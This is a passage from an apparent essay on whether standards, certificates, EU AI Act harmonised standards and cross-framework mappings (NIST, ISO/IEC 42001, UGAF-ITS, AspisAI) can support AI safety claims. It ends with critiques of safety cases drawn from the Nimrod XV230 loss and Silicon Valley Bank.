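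Finally, an assessor checks the control using the three methods in NIST's companion guide, SP 800-53A. NIST defines examining as studying documents and other records, interviewing as holding discussions with the people involved, and testing as exercising an activity or mechanism under specified conditions to compare the actual and expected results. For AC-6(7), an assessor might examine the records of the last four reviews, interview the manager about how she decided that an account still needed access, and then try to copy the weights using an account that lost access in the latest review. If the copy succeeds, the control didn't work, even though the records were in order.

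An assessor can learn a lot from well-chosen records alone. An assessor using the AT&T worksheet for AC-2 examines the list of active accounts, the list of people who recently left and the date each user last logged in. An active account belonging to someone who has left is a fault, and a login after that person's last day is a worse one.

How much an assessment shows depends on how thorough it is. In a related guide for contractors' systems, NIST lets the customer set the assessment's depth and coverage. Suppose that two of the developer's 40 accounts have access they shouldn't. One assessor could check five accounts at random and another could check all 40, and both could report that they assessed AC-6(7). The first would miss both problem accounts with probability (35 × 34)/(40 × 39), or about 76%, while the second would have a good chance of finding them.

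NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) warns that assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results" or paperwork for passing audits. When NIST announced the final version, it said the procedures verify that an organisation has implemented its controls, that the controls meet their stated objectives, and that they achieve the desired security and privacy outcomes. An assessor can quickly confirm that controls are implemented, but a safety claim needs evidence that they achieve the desired outcomes, which is much harder to establish.

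Still, this is a good trace. A reader with access can go from the claim ("insiders can't misuse the model") to a numbered control, then to the text filled into the control's blanks, the record of a review, and the result of a test. The trace supports one branch of a safety case, but it provides no evidence about what the model does when a customer asks it for help with an attack.

### A standard for managing AI

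In December 2023, ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for an AI management system. Such a system consists of the policies, roles, procedures and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI work. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) outlines the standard's contents. The organisation must assess risks and the impact of any system that could seriously affect people or society. It must then carry out its plans, check the results and improve. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives.

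An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Certificates typically last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. According to Dhiman, the standard governs an organisation's processes, while context, contract or law determines which risks are high or unacceptable. An organisation could therefore meet every requirement while its models remain easy to misuse, as long as it identified this risk, decided what to do about it and kept the records.

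BSI, a British company, certifies organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. Three of its auditors, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), similarly say in *EN 18286* that the standard addresses whether an organisation governs its development and use of AI responsibly. In their slides, they describe BSI's tests of AI models, which it sells separately, as complementary to certification. BSI thus doesn't present the certificate as a test of a model, though it has a commercial reason to make the certificate sound impressive.

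### Following a certificate back

Suppose a fictional developer states on its website, beside a link to its newest model, that the company is "certified to ISO/IEC 42001". A customer wants to know what the certification implies about the model.

The certificate names the company, the standard and the certifier, and is valid from March 2025 to March 2028. It shows that auditors found the company's management system satisfactory in early 2025, and presumably at each yearly visit since. It doesn't name any model, and the company may release a dozen during those three years. A jump in hacking ability as large as the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would not change the certificate.

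Next, the customer reads the certificate's scope, which describes the activities the auditors covered. If the scope is "operation of the customer service assistant, Dublin office", and a team in another city trained the new model, the trace ends there because the certificate doesn't cover this system. If the scope is "development and operation of all AI models", the customer knows that the company's procedures apply to the team that built the model, but not what those procedures are. Organisations can select among the 38 controls, so the customer would also need the company's statement of which ones it applies.

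The third thing to check is whether an accreditation body has assessed the certifier, since unaccredited firms also sell certificates. A standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, has existed since 2025 and appears in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's official list of AI standards. Accreditation gives the customer a reason to trust that the auditors can competently audit management systems, but it provides no evidence about the model.

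Auditors work from samples. If the company has 24 AI systems and the auditors read the impact assessments for four of them, chosen at random, there is a one in six chance that they read this model's. Sensible auditors would start with the riskiest systems, which improves the odds, but the customer can't tell from the certificate whether they did. For any system outside the sample, the evidence is that the company followed its procedures for other systems.

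Suppose the auditors did pick this model. They find an impact assessment, a report that the model failed to break into a simulated network in 20 attempts, and the minutes of the meeting that approved its release. These are the first records in the trace that describe the model's behaviour. The auditors check that the company ran the test its procedures require and that the right people considered the result. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum number of attempts and no cyber threshold, so it gives them no basis for failing a test as too small. If the model had broken in nine times and the committee had accepted the risk and recorded its reasons, those records might also conform.

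The trace leads back to the company's own test and threshold, which is where the argument for shared standards began. A customer probably couldn't trace the claim this far, because companies tend to publish the certificate but not the audit report.

The certificate is still worth having because the safety of a capable model depends partly on the organisation that runs it. A developer with no list of its models, or with nobody responsible for acting on a bad test result, ought to fail the audit. The website's statement would be accurate if it read, "An accredited auditor has checked how we manage the development of our models." Most readers would correctly understand that as a claim about management.

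### When the law accepts a standard as proof

The European Union has given some standards legal force. Most of the duties in its AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or police use in investigations. The term here refers to how AI is used and is unrelated to the cyber threshold in the earlier example. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters including risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The Act states these requirements in general terms, and technical standards supply the detail.

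The European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so a regulator who doubts the system has to show that it breaks the law. Providers may comply in some other way, but then they have to persuade the regulator with their own reasoning, which amounts to writing something like a safety case.

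The presumption of conformity provides an agreed rule for getting from the standard to the conclusion, which the claim to "align with" NIST's framework lacked. In Toulmin's terms, this rule is the warrant, and a statute backs it. The Commission also requires each cited standard to have an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, so a reader can trace an article of the law to a clause and from there to the provider's records.

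But the European Commission notes in its request to the standards bodies that conformity with a standard, or part of one, creates the presumption only for the requirements which that standard or part covers. The presumption is also only one of legal compliance, so a system can have it and still be unsafe if the standard or the law omits a danger.

### Why Europe did not adopt the international standards

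As the law took shape, the Commission's in-house scientists at the Joint Research Centre (JRC) examined whether existing ISO/IEC standards could simply be cited. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the international standards under consideration only partly covered the Act's requirements. The JRC's 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, explains what was missing.

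Its main objection is that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects one good applicant in 50 because of their age. The employer has plenty of other applicants and may rate this a minor risk to its business, but it is a serious harm to the person who doesn't get the job. An employer could follow a standard built around its own objectives in good faith and never prioritise the problem.

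The JRC also found that the existing documents cover organisations, whereas the Act covers products. A provider needs to know what to do about a particular system from its first design until after its sale, and a well-run company can still sell a bad product. Some of the documents contain only guidance and recommendations, which can't support a presumption of conformity because they set no requirements that a provider could fail to meet. Many of the documents also don't address newer kinds of system, including those based on generative AI.

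The JRC describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act", although it thinks a new standard could borrow some of its clauses. The BSI auditors compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The table gives part of their comparison.

| Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
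|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing equivalent |
| Design checks and tests for each AI system | Requirements on processes, with controls the organisation can select |
| Procedures for managing data | Controls the organisation can select |
| Monitoring of each system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's own performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents to authorities | Nothing equivalent |

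BSI stands to earn money from certifying companies to a second standard, so its auditors have an interest in finding gaps. But the JRC has no such interest, and it had reached a similar view two years earlier. The European committee that writes the AI standards acted on the same concern. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that the committee declined to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context".

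### One standard so far

Writing new standards took much longer than the Commission had planned. It requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted an emergency measure. Draft standards normally go through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the enquiry went well, the committee could skip the vote and deal with any comments in the standard's next version. A small group would also finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because a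 standard has a weaker claim to pool many people's experience if some of their comments are left for the next version.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management and came out in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act when the Parliament updated its briefing a week later. The others, on subjects such as logging, data and cybersecurity, were in development. CEN-CENELEC had sent out a draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), for enquiry in May.

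Meanwhile, legislators moved the deadlines. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the late standards among its reasons for the change. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline. Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and makers of regulated products that contain AI have until 2 August 2028. The law's reliance on shared standards has therefore delayed protection by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for regulated products. This delay is a real drawback of the approach, and a regulator who accepted written safety cases might have avoided it.

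The process has also drawn complaints because private bodies write documents that have legal effect. A non-governmental organisation took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

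EN 18286 avoids some of the problems with tracing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to its evidence. It covers a defined set of AI systems, and Naderi and colleagues say that a provider must hold evidence for each one. It defines quality by legal requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, instead of the usual needs of customers and other interested parties. A customer who traces a claim of conformity with EN 18286 should therefore reach a file about the specific system.

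The file would show that the provider manages the system's compliance. Whether the system is accurate or robust enough is left to standards that don't exist yet, and even those may not settle it. The JRC doubts that any general standard can prescribe accuracy measures and pass marks for every high-risk system. It wants the standards to make providers show that the measures and pass marks they chose are appropriate. This is stricter than letting providers choose freely, but it still leaves the choice to them. Conforming to such a standard would therefore take much the same work as writing a safety case.

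Developers of frontier models have even less to conform to. The Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, the large models that can do many kinds of task, but as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any. Developers therefore can't yet cite one to support a claim about these models. The Commission points them to a voluntary code of practice instead. Following the code may help a company comply with the Act, but it brings no presumption of conformity.

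### California's duty to explain

California took a different approach to the shortage of standards. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law doesn't name any standards or specify how many a developer must use.

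*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and empowers public bodies to check. The disclosures should help later lawmakers write better rules. For example, if most developers rely on the same few standards, lawmakers will have some idea of which standards are practical.

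Much depends on how detailed the frameworks are, and the Carnegie report lists this among the choices California still has to make. If a developer wrote only that its framework "draws on NIST and ISO standards", a reader would learn almost nothing. The developer could instead write, "Every 90 days we review the access of everyone who can copy our model's weights, as SP 800-53 control AC-6(7) requires, and an outside assessor tested this in May." Because a developer must comply with its own framework, this statement would also commit it to doing the next review on time.

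## The case for mapping one framework onto another

Suppose a developer sells a hiring tool to three employers. A German employer needs the documents that the AI Act requires, a second wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a third asks how the developer follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Each framework calls for some record of the tool's risks. A developer that treats them separately will write three risk registers, and when its engineers find a new fault, somebody has to remember to update all three.

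The alternative is to keep one register, with a mapping that shows which parts of each framework it addresses. This saves money, but safety is the better reason to do it. Three registers become inconsistent over time, whereas a correction to a single register reaches every claim that relies on it. A mapping can also expose gaps. If it lists no practice beside the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, the developer knows it still has to build a process for reporting them. And a customer who knows only NIST's framework can use the mapping to navigate evidence that the developer gathered for an ISO audit.

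Experts can also share their mappings. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes how people used to compare two security documents, for example by pasting both into a spreadsheet and working through them section by section. Everyone who needed the same comparison repeated the work, and different people found different links. NIST now runs a public catalogue of mappings so that many organisations can use one expert's work.

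### Three frameworks in twelve controls

*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) merges ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and NIST's framework into 12 controls for AI in transport. At a smart road junction, a carmaker, a roadside equipment firm and a transport authority may each hold part of the evidence, so separate compliance programmes are especially wasteful.

The team began by splitting the three documents into 154 obligations: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from NIST's framework. They left out duties that only an outside body can carry out, such as those of market surveillance authorities. They labelled each obligation by subject, type and the evidence it needs, and then compared obligations using three tests:

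- **Intent.** Do both obligations concern the same thing, such as a dataset, and require the same action on it?
- **Evidence.** Would one document, produced once, satisfy an assessor who asked about either?
- **Strictness.** Does everything that satisfies one obligation also satisfy the other?

Obligations that pass the intent test merge into a single control. If one is stricter, the control adopts it and keeps a link to the weaker one. If neither is stricter, the control requires both. They can still merge if they fail the evidence test, but the control then needs more than one document.

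For example, all three frameworks impose data quality obligations. The AI Act's Article 10 was stricter than the matching ISO controls, so it set the objective of the merged control. Checking for unfair bias became a separate control because it is a different action on the same data. Article 10 also permits some use of sensitive personal data to detect bias. Neither of the other frameworks has a comparable provision, so the team kept this one as an extension instead of forcing a match.

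The team implemented the whole scheme in software and ran it on four invented deployments, from a city junction with 12 AI components to a rural one with two. The city junction needed 20 documents instead of the 37 that three separate programmes would produce, a cut of 46%. The rural junction needed 12 instead of 16. These savings depend on the team's own list of the documents that separate programmes would produce. With a shorter list of 33, the saving for the city junction falls to 39%.

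The software also reported 100% traceability, meaning every link between an obligation, a control and a document was intact. Butt and colleagues say this confirms only that their catalogue is consistent with itself. It doesn't confirm that the sources exist. The catalogue cites 12 areas of ISO/IEC 42001's annex, numbered up to A.18, but the paper says the annex has only nine. At least three of the cited areas must be wrong, yet the links to them passed because the software checks them against its own catalogue, not the published standard.

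The software also cannot check whether 12 is the right number of controls. When the team regrouped the obligations into eight controls, the structural results they relied on did not change. They prefer 12 because it separates activities that happen at different times, such as designing human oversight and overriding a system. That is a sensible reason, but it rests on the team's judgement, and no outside expert has yet checked the mapping.

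### Saying how two items are related

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), NIST's guide to making mappings, begins with the problem that many existing mappings don't specify how two items are related. For example, a table might link some standard's control on identity governance to AC-2, the account management control in SP 800-53, without showing whether the two are equivalent, whether one is part of the other or must come before it, or whether they merely overlap. The table saves a little time by showing where to look, but the reader still has to study both documents.

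Mappings also tend not to state their purpose, so users have to guess what the experts who made them intended. Scarfone and colleagues ask experts to record who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of items it covers, which direction it runs, and how exhaustive it is. The expert then chooses one of four styles.

| Style | What it records | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | That two items are related, and nothing more | Pointing readers to further information |
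| Supportive | How one item helps to achieve another | Linking requirements to the measures that meet them |
| Set theory | How far two items overlap | Comparing two versions of a standard |
| Structural | Which item sits under which heading | Showing the hierarchy within a document |

Anyone can turn one of the other styles into a crosswalk by deleting the labels, but adding labels to a crosswalk requires an expert to reread both items.

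The supportive style has six labels. Two items can be "identical" (the same words), "equivalent" (the same meaning in different words), "contrary" (they contradict each other somewhere) or unrelated. Otherwise one "supports" the other, or "is supported by" it. In NIST's definition, A supports B if applying A, alone or with other things, achieves B "in whole or in part". This covers a lot, so an expert can add one of three properties:

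- **Example of.** A is one way to achieve B, but there are others. An AI developer might use a filter on customers' requests to limit misuse, but it could limit misuse in other ways.
- **Integral to.** A is a component of B, and nobody can achieve B without it. Removing access that staff no longer need is integral to managing their accounts.
- **Precedes.** A has to come first but isn't part of B. A developer needs a list of its models before it can assess the risks of each one.

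One item can have different properties in different rows. In a NIST security project, the component that manages users' identities is integral to account management, but it precedes the control on information flow, because a system has to identify users before it can determine what data they may receive. A table that listed only "supports" in both rows would omit this difference.

The set-theory style has five labels: "subset of", "superset of", "equal", "intersects with" and "no relationship". Each label needs a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the words), semantic (comparing the meanings) or functional (comparing the results of carrying the items out). NIST illustrates this with two requirements on managing identities and credentials, one from its Cybersecurity Framework and one from its Privacy Framework. They match almost word for word, except that one covers "users" and the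 other "individuals". Syntactically, they intersect. Semantically, they are equal if the two words mean the same thing in both documents, but the "users" requirement is a subset of the "individuals" requirement if users are only some of the individuals.

The rationale for a mapping matters a great deal for AI because a syntactic comparison would match "high-risk" in the AI Act with "high-risk" in the invented cyber claim, although the two meanings are unrelated.

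### When relations combine

Mapping every framework to every other takes too much work. Ten frameworks would need 45 tables, whereas mapping nine of them to the tenth needs only nine. So people tend to map each framework to one well-known document and use those mappings to infer how the frameworks relate to each other.

NIST's catalogue includes a tool that does this. Keller and colleagues give the example of requirement 3.4.1 in SP 800-171, a NIST guide for contractors. Requirement 3.4.1 is linked to the SP 800-53 control CM-8, which is linked in turn to four items in the Cybersecurity Framework. A user can then investigate whether 3.4.1 relates to those four items. NIST treats such inferred links as a starting point and calls them "non-authoritative".

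We can treat each item as the set of things it requires. If A is a subset of B, and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. Overlap does not necessarily carry through in the same way. If A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {3, 4, 5} and C = {5, 6, 7}, then A overlaps B and B overlaps C, but A and C share nothing.

A broad item in the middle causes the same trouble. If A = {1, 2}, B = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and C = {5, 6}, then A and C are both subsets of B but share no elements. This is likely to be common, because people often choose broad frameworks for the middle. The table shows what follows from some pairs of relations.

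| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Superset | Superset | A is a superset of C |
| Superset | Intersects | They share something |
| Intersects | Subset | They share something |
| Superset | Subset | They share at least B |
| Subset | Intersects | They may share nothing |
| Subset | Superset | They may share nothing |
| Intersects | Intersects | They may share nothing |

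If either A or C is "equal" to B, then A and C have the same relation as the other pair. "No relationship" usually supports very little inference, because A and C may be related to each other even if neither is related to B. A company that uses the middle framework to look for gaps can therefore find gaps that aren't there.

The direction of a mapping is easy to get wrong. Suppose a control is a subset of a framework item, which is a subset of a legal requirement. The control is then also a subset of the legal requirement, so a company that implements it has done only part of what the law requires. The mapping shows that implementing the control meets the requirement only if every step from the control to the law is "equal" or "superset".

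Joining mappings from different authors can also cause errors, because two correct mappings may use "subset" in opposite directions. If the sets contain requirements, "review access every 90 days" is a subset of "review access every 90 days and keep a log", but if they contain companies that comply, the second is a subset of the first. Butt and colleagues' definition of strictness runs in the same direction as the company example, because it uses the set of all ways to satisfy an obligation, which shrinks as the obligation demands more.

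#### From a control to a law

For example, a developer might want to show that AC-6(7), the SP 800-53 control on reviewing users' privileges, helps meet the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. The developer finds a framework, invented for this example, that is already mapped to both. The numbers match the sets above.

| Requirement | AC-6(7) | Framework item on staff roles | Human oversight under the AI Act |
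|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set how often to review privileges | Yes | | |
| 2. Review whether users still need them | Yes | | |
| 3. Remove access that people don't need | Yes | Yes | |
| 4. Write down each person's role | | Yes | |
| 5. Make sure someone can stop the system | | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Make sure that person understands its limits | | | Yes |
| 7. Let that person overrule its output | | | Yes |

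A crosswalk would show an unbroken trace from AC-6(7) to the law, and the developer might write, "Our access reviews support human oversight under the AI Act." But the reviews don't help meet any of the oversight requirements in the last column. Each link is correct by itself, so a reader would have to compare the two ends of the trace to see that the claim fails.

The label "supports" has the same weakness, since A may help with one part of B while a different part of B helps with C. Scarfone and colleagues warn readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. The added properties help somewhat. If a law can't be met without a framework item, and the item can't be achieved without a control, then the law can't be met without the control. So "integral to" holds across both mappings, but it shows only that the control is necessary, and a company with nine of ten necessary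 controls still wouldn't meet the law. If the control is integral to an item that is only an example of how to meet the law, the company may be able to meet the law without either.

NIST lets mapmakers automatically convert most set-theory labels into supportive ones, such as "subset of" into "supports (integral to)". NIST gives no conversion for "intersects with" because that label shows that two items overlap but not how. The Secure Controls Framework has one row with each label for Govern 1.0. A company that fully implements the control in the "subset of" row should have covered Govern 1.0, but one that relies on the "intersects with" row still needs an expert to read both texts.

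Keller and colleagues caution that even when the tool infers an equal relation between two items, implementing one doesn't imply compliance with the other. One reason might be that assessors expect different evidence. For example, two frameworks could both require a company to restrict access to its models, but one assessor might accept a written policy while the other tests access by trying to copy the weights.

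### Where the three AI frameworks don't match

So far, each example has involved items of much the same kind. Dhiman argues that ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the AI Act differ in ways that no table of matching clauses can remove.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST's framework | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary, with certificates | Voluntary, without certificates | Binding law |
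| Subject | An organisation's management system | Managing risk throughout a system's life | AI systems, and the roles of those who supply and use them |
| Idea of risk | Something the organisation assesses and keeps working to reduce | Something to measure repeatedly in context | A category set in advance, mainly by a system's intended purpose |

Because ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary and the Act is law, a certificate for the standard can't substitute for compliance with the Act. Dhiman calls treating it as a substitute "a category error with liability consequences". Even an accurate mapping from the standard to the Act doesn't change that, because only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity.

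The difference in subject affects how many records a company needs. One policy on data quality may satisfy an ISO auditor for the whole organisation. If the company has six high-risk systems, it also needs evidence under Article 10 about the data behind each of them. One row in the mapping can therefore stand for one policy and six sets of records, and a company that has only the policy may wrongly think it has met both requirements.

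Legal roles can also change while the technology stays in place. Butt and colleagues describe a transport authority that retrains a model it bought, using local traffic data. Under the AI Act, the authority may then become the system's provider and take on a provider's duties. The software still runs on the same roadside computer, so a mapping that assigned duties by location would miss the change. UGAF-ITS therefore records who is legally accountable separately from where the system runs.

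The two frameworks' different ideas of risk can produce verdicts that look contradictory. A bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk under the AI Act because the law lists that use. The bank might measure the system's errors in context, as NIST's framework suggests, and find that little risk remains. Both verdicts can be right, but averaging them to "medium" in a shared risk register would give a rating that neither framework supports. Dhiman therefore recommends recording each verdict separately.

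Dhiman still favours a shared evidence base. For a tool that decides which medical scans a radiologist should read first, the same clinical validation and robustness tests can serve all three frameworks. Because of the mismatches, the company can reuse a test result but must work out separately what it shows under each framework. UGAF-ITS similarly lets the strictest requirement, often the law, determine what the shared documents must contain.

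### Can AI models draw the links?

Making a mapping takes a lot of reading. The 154 obligations in UGAF-ITS form 7,739 possible cross-framework pairs. An expert who spent five minutes on each pair would need about 645 hours, and would have to redo some of the work whenever a framework changed. This raises the question of whether an AI model could do it.

Researchers at the Japan AI Safety Institute tested part of the task in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026). They compared the research agenda of the UK's AISI with each of nine other policy documents, using a fixed list of 15 activities such as red-teaming, ensuring data quality and sharing information about incidents. For each activity, a model summarised what each document contained, described the differences and scored the similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

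Scores differed greatly between models, even with the same prompts and settings. Three experts scored two of the nine comparisons, which involved White House documents from 2023 and 2025. The models' scores differed from the experts' by an average of one to two points. On this scale, two points separate "partial overlap" from "slight overlap".

The experts didn't fully agree with one another either. Their published scores differ by about 0.8 points on average, and by about 1.0 for the 2025 document. They gave scores of 0, 2 and 3 for how closely that document matched AISI's agenda on security. On the harder comparison, the best models were therefore not much further from the experts than the experts were from each other, while the worst were clearly further away.

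The five models were Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Next 80B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron Nano 3 30B. None of them is close to the strongest models of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about what AI can do now. Semitsu and colleagues also gave the models no worked examples or detailed scoring guide, and they think this contributed to the gap. In other respects the test was easier than the full task, because ChatGPT-5.2 had already extracted the activities from every document and sorted them into the 15 categories. The researchers didn't test that step, though an invented or missed activity would have affected every step after it. The experts worked from the same extracted lists and saw the models' summaries, so their scores couldn't reliably reveal such errors.

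The larger problem for safety claims is that similarity between two documents doesn't show that evidence gathered for one supports a claim under the other. Two documents could score 5 on red-teaming because both encourage it in nearly the same words, even if neither specifies what a company must do. Even if a stronger model matched the experts' scores perfectly, a company still couldn't tell from those scores whether it could reuse its evidence.

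### Fixed rules as a check

*AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the unreliability of models by having a model suggest links and using fixed rules to decide whether to accept them. It applies this method to 26 requirements from four sources: ISO/IEC 27001 (a standard for information security management), NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the Cyber Essentials scheme, and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law).

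The program accepts a suggested link only if both requirements exist in its database, the type of relation is on a permitted list, and the link is consistent with NIST's published references. It always gives the same result for the same suggestion.

Once the links are in place, the program checks evidence by comparing recorded values with stated conditions. One rule covers a requirement from each of three sources, ISO/IEC 27001, the Cybersecurity Framework and Cyber Essentials. It checks whether the company has an approved access policy and uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for at least 90% of accounts. The simulated company in the test reported having both, with 95% of accounts covered, so the program marked it compliant with all three requirements after a single check. Another rule required encryption to cover at least 95% of data. The company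 reported 85%, so the program marked it partially compliant and identified the figure that fell short, which is more useful to an engineer or auditor than a similarity score of 3.

Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues compared seven of their own links with NIST's references. Four matched exactly, and the other three led to different controls in the same ISO family. They don't count those three as errors, but the difference can matter in an audit. For example, AC-2 (account management) and AC-6 (least privilege) belong to the same family in SP 800-53, but good evidence of account management doesn't show that accounts have only the access they need.

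The references also have limited authority. NIST's guide classes those in the Cybersecurity Framework as crosswalks, so a link that agrees with them has passed a check for relevance, but support for one linked item might still not carry over to the other.

Fixed rules still depend on human judgement, because somebody chose 90% as the threshold for all three requirements. If one of the standards required multi-factor authentication on every account, a company that used it on 95% of accounts would pass the rule but fail the standard. The program also accepts whatever a company declares, as Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues found when they tried to trick it. A company that entered 95% without turning on multi-factor authentication would receive three favourable verdicts, each with a complete trace.

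The program did better when it used records that its designers hadn't written. They gave it public security data on the open-source project Prometheus, and it found that eight of ten controls were in place. The other two were not, because Prometheus depended on software with known vulnerabilities and had releases without digital signatures. The check worked because the data came from a scan of the project and not from the project's own description.

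### Testing whether a mapping preserves support

Butt and colleagues plan to have two outside practitioners label 30 obligations by subject, type and where in a transport system they apply, and to measure how often the labels match. This would show whether the method gives consistent results when other people use it. But practitioners who agree that two obligations concern human oversight may still disagree about whether one document satisfies both.

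UGAF-ITS already tests whether one document would satisfy both requirements, but its own team made those judgments. A stronger study would use people qualified to assess compliance with the AI Act. A company would supply evidence it had prepared for, say, ISO/IEC 42001, and the researchers would pick a random sample of the links that, according to the mapping, let the company reuse that evidence for the Act. The assessors would then judge the evidence without seeing the mapping. Each time they found it insufficient, the mapping would have been wrong to treat it as reusable.

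The study would need two comparisons to interpret its results. Assessors should also judge evidence prepared specifically for the AI Act, since they will sometimes reject that too. The researchers should also damage some files on purpose, for instance by removing the records on a particular hiring tool and leaving only the company's general policy. A good mapping would already have noted that the ISO evidence might lack those records.

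Thirty links would be too few. Even if assessors accepted the evidence for all 30, the upper bound on the mapping's failure rate, at 95% confidence, would be nearly one link in ten. With 300 links and no failures, that bound drops to about one in 100. Researchers would also have to test inferred links end to end, because two correct links can produce a false one, as in the access-review example. And they would have to repeat at least part of the study when a framework changed, as NIST's is about to.

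## The case against relying on documents

Written arguments, certificates and mappings are all documents about a system. Critics object that an organisation can produce well-ordered documents while the system stays dangerous. Their standard example is a British military aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot air duct, probably after an overflow during mid-air refuelling. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, finished 18 months earlier. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into how the safety case had failed and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

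### How the Nimrod's safety case passed

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It produced a large amount of paperwork stating that the aircraft was safe.

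BAE's engineers had listed the hazard that probably destroyed XV230, a fire starting at the duct, as H73. But they left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. According to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team hadn't read them carefully, and when it later went through the outstanding risks itself, it rated H73 "Tolerable".

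In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

Anyone who had traced the safety claim backward in 2004 would have reached H73 within a few steps and seen that nobody had properly assessed it. The links worked, but the people responsible for following them did not do so.

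### Looking for proof of safety

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) argues that safety cases have a built-in bias. People tend to look for evidence of whatever they set out to show, and to read doubtful evidence in its favour. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is safe, but would run different tests if asked to find out how it could kill someone. In the invented cyber claim, somebody who wants to show that the model is weak has little reason to continue after 20 failed break-ins, while somebody who wants to show that it is dangerous would try better tools.

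The Nimrod fits this account well. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave lists self-fulfilling arguments among a dozen faults of military safety cases in general. He warns that Goal Structuring Notation can encourage them, because the top box of the diagram already contains the desired conclusion.

Kroll and colleagues describe something similar in banking. Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank found in a stress test that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. They responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that caused the bank to fail.

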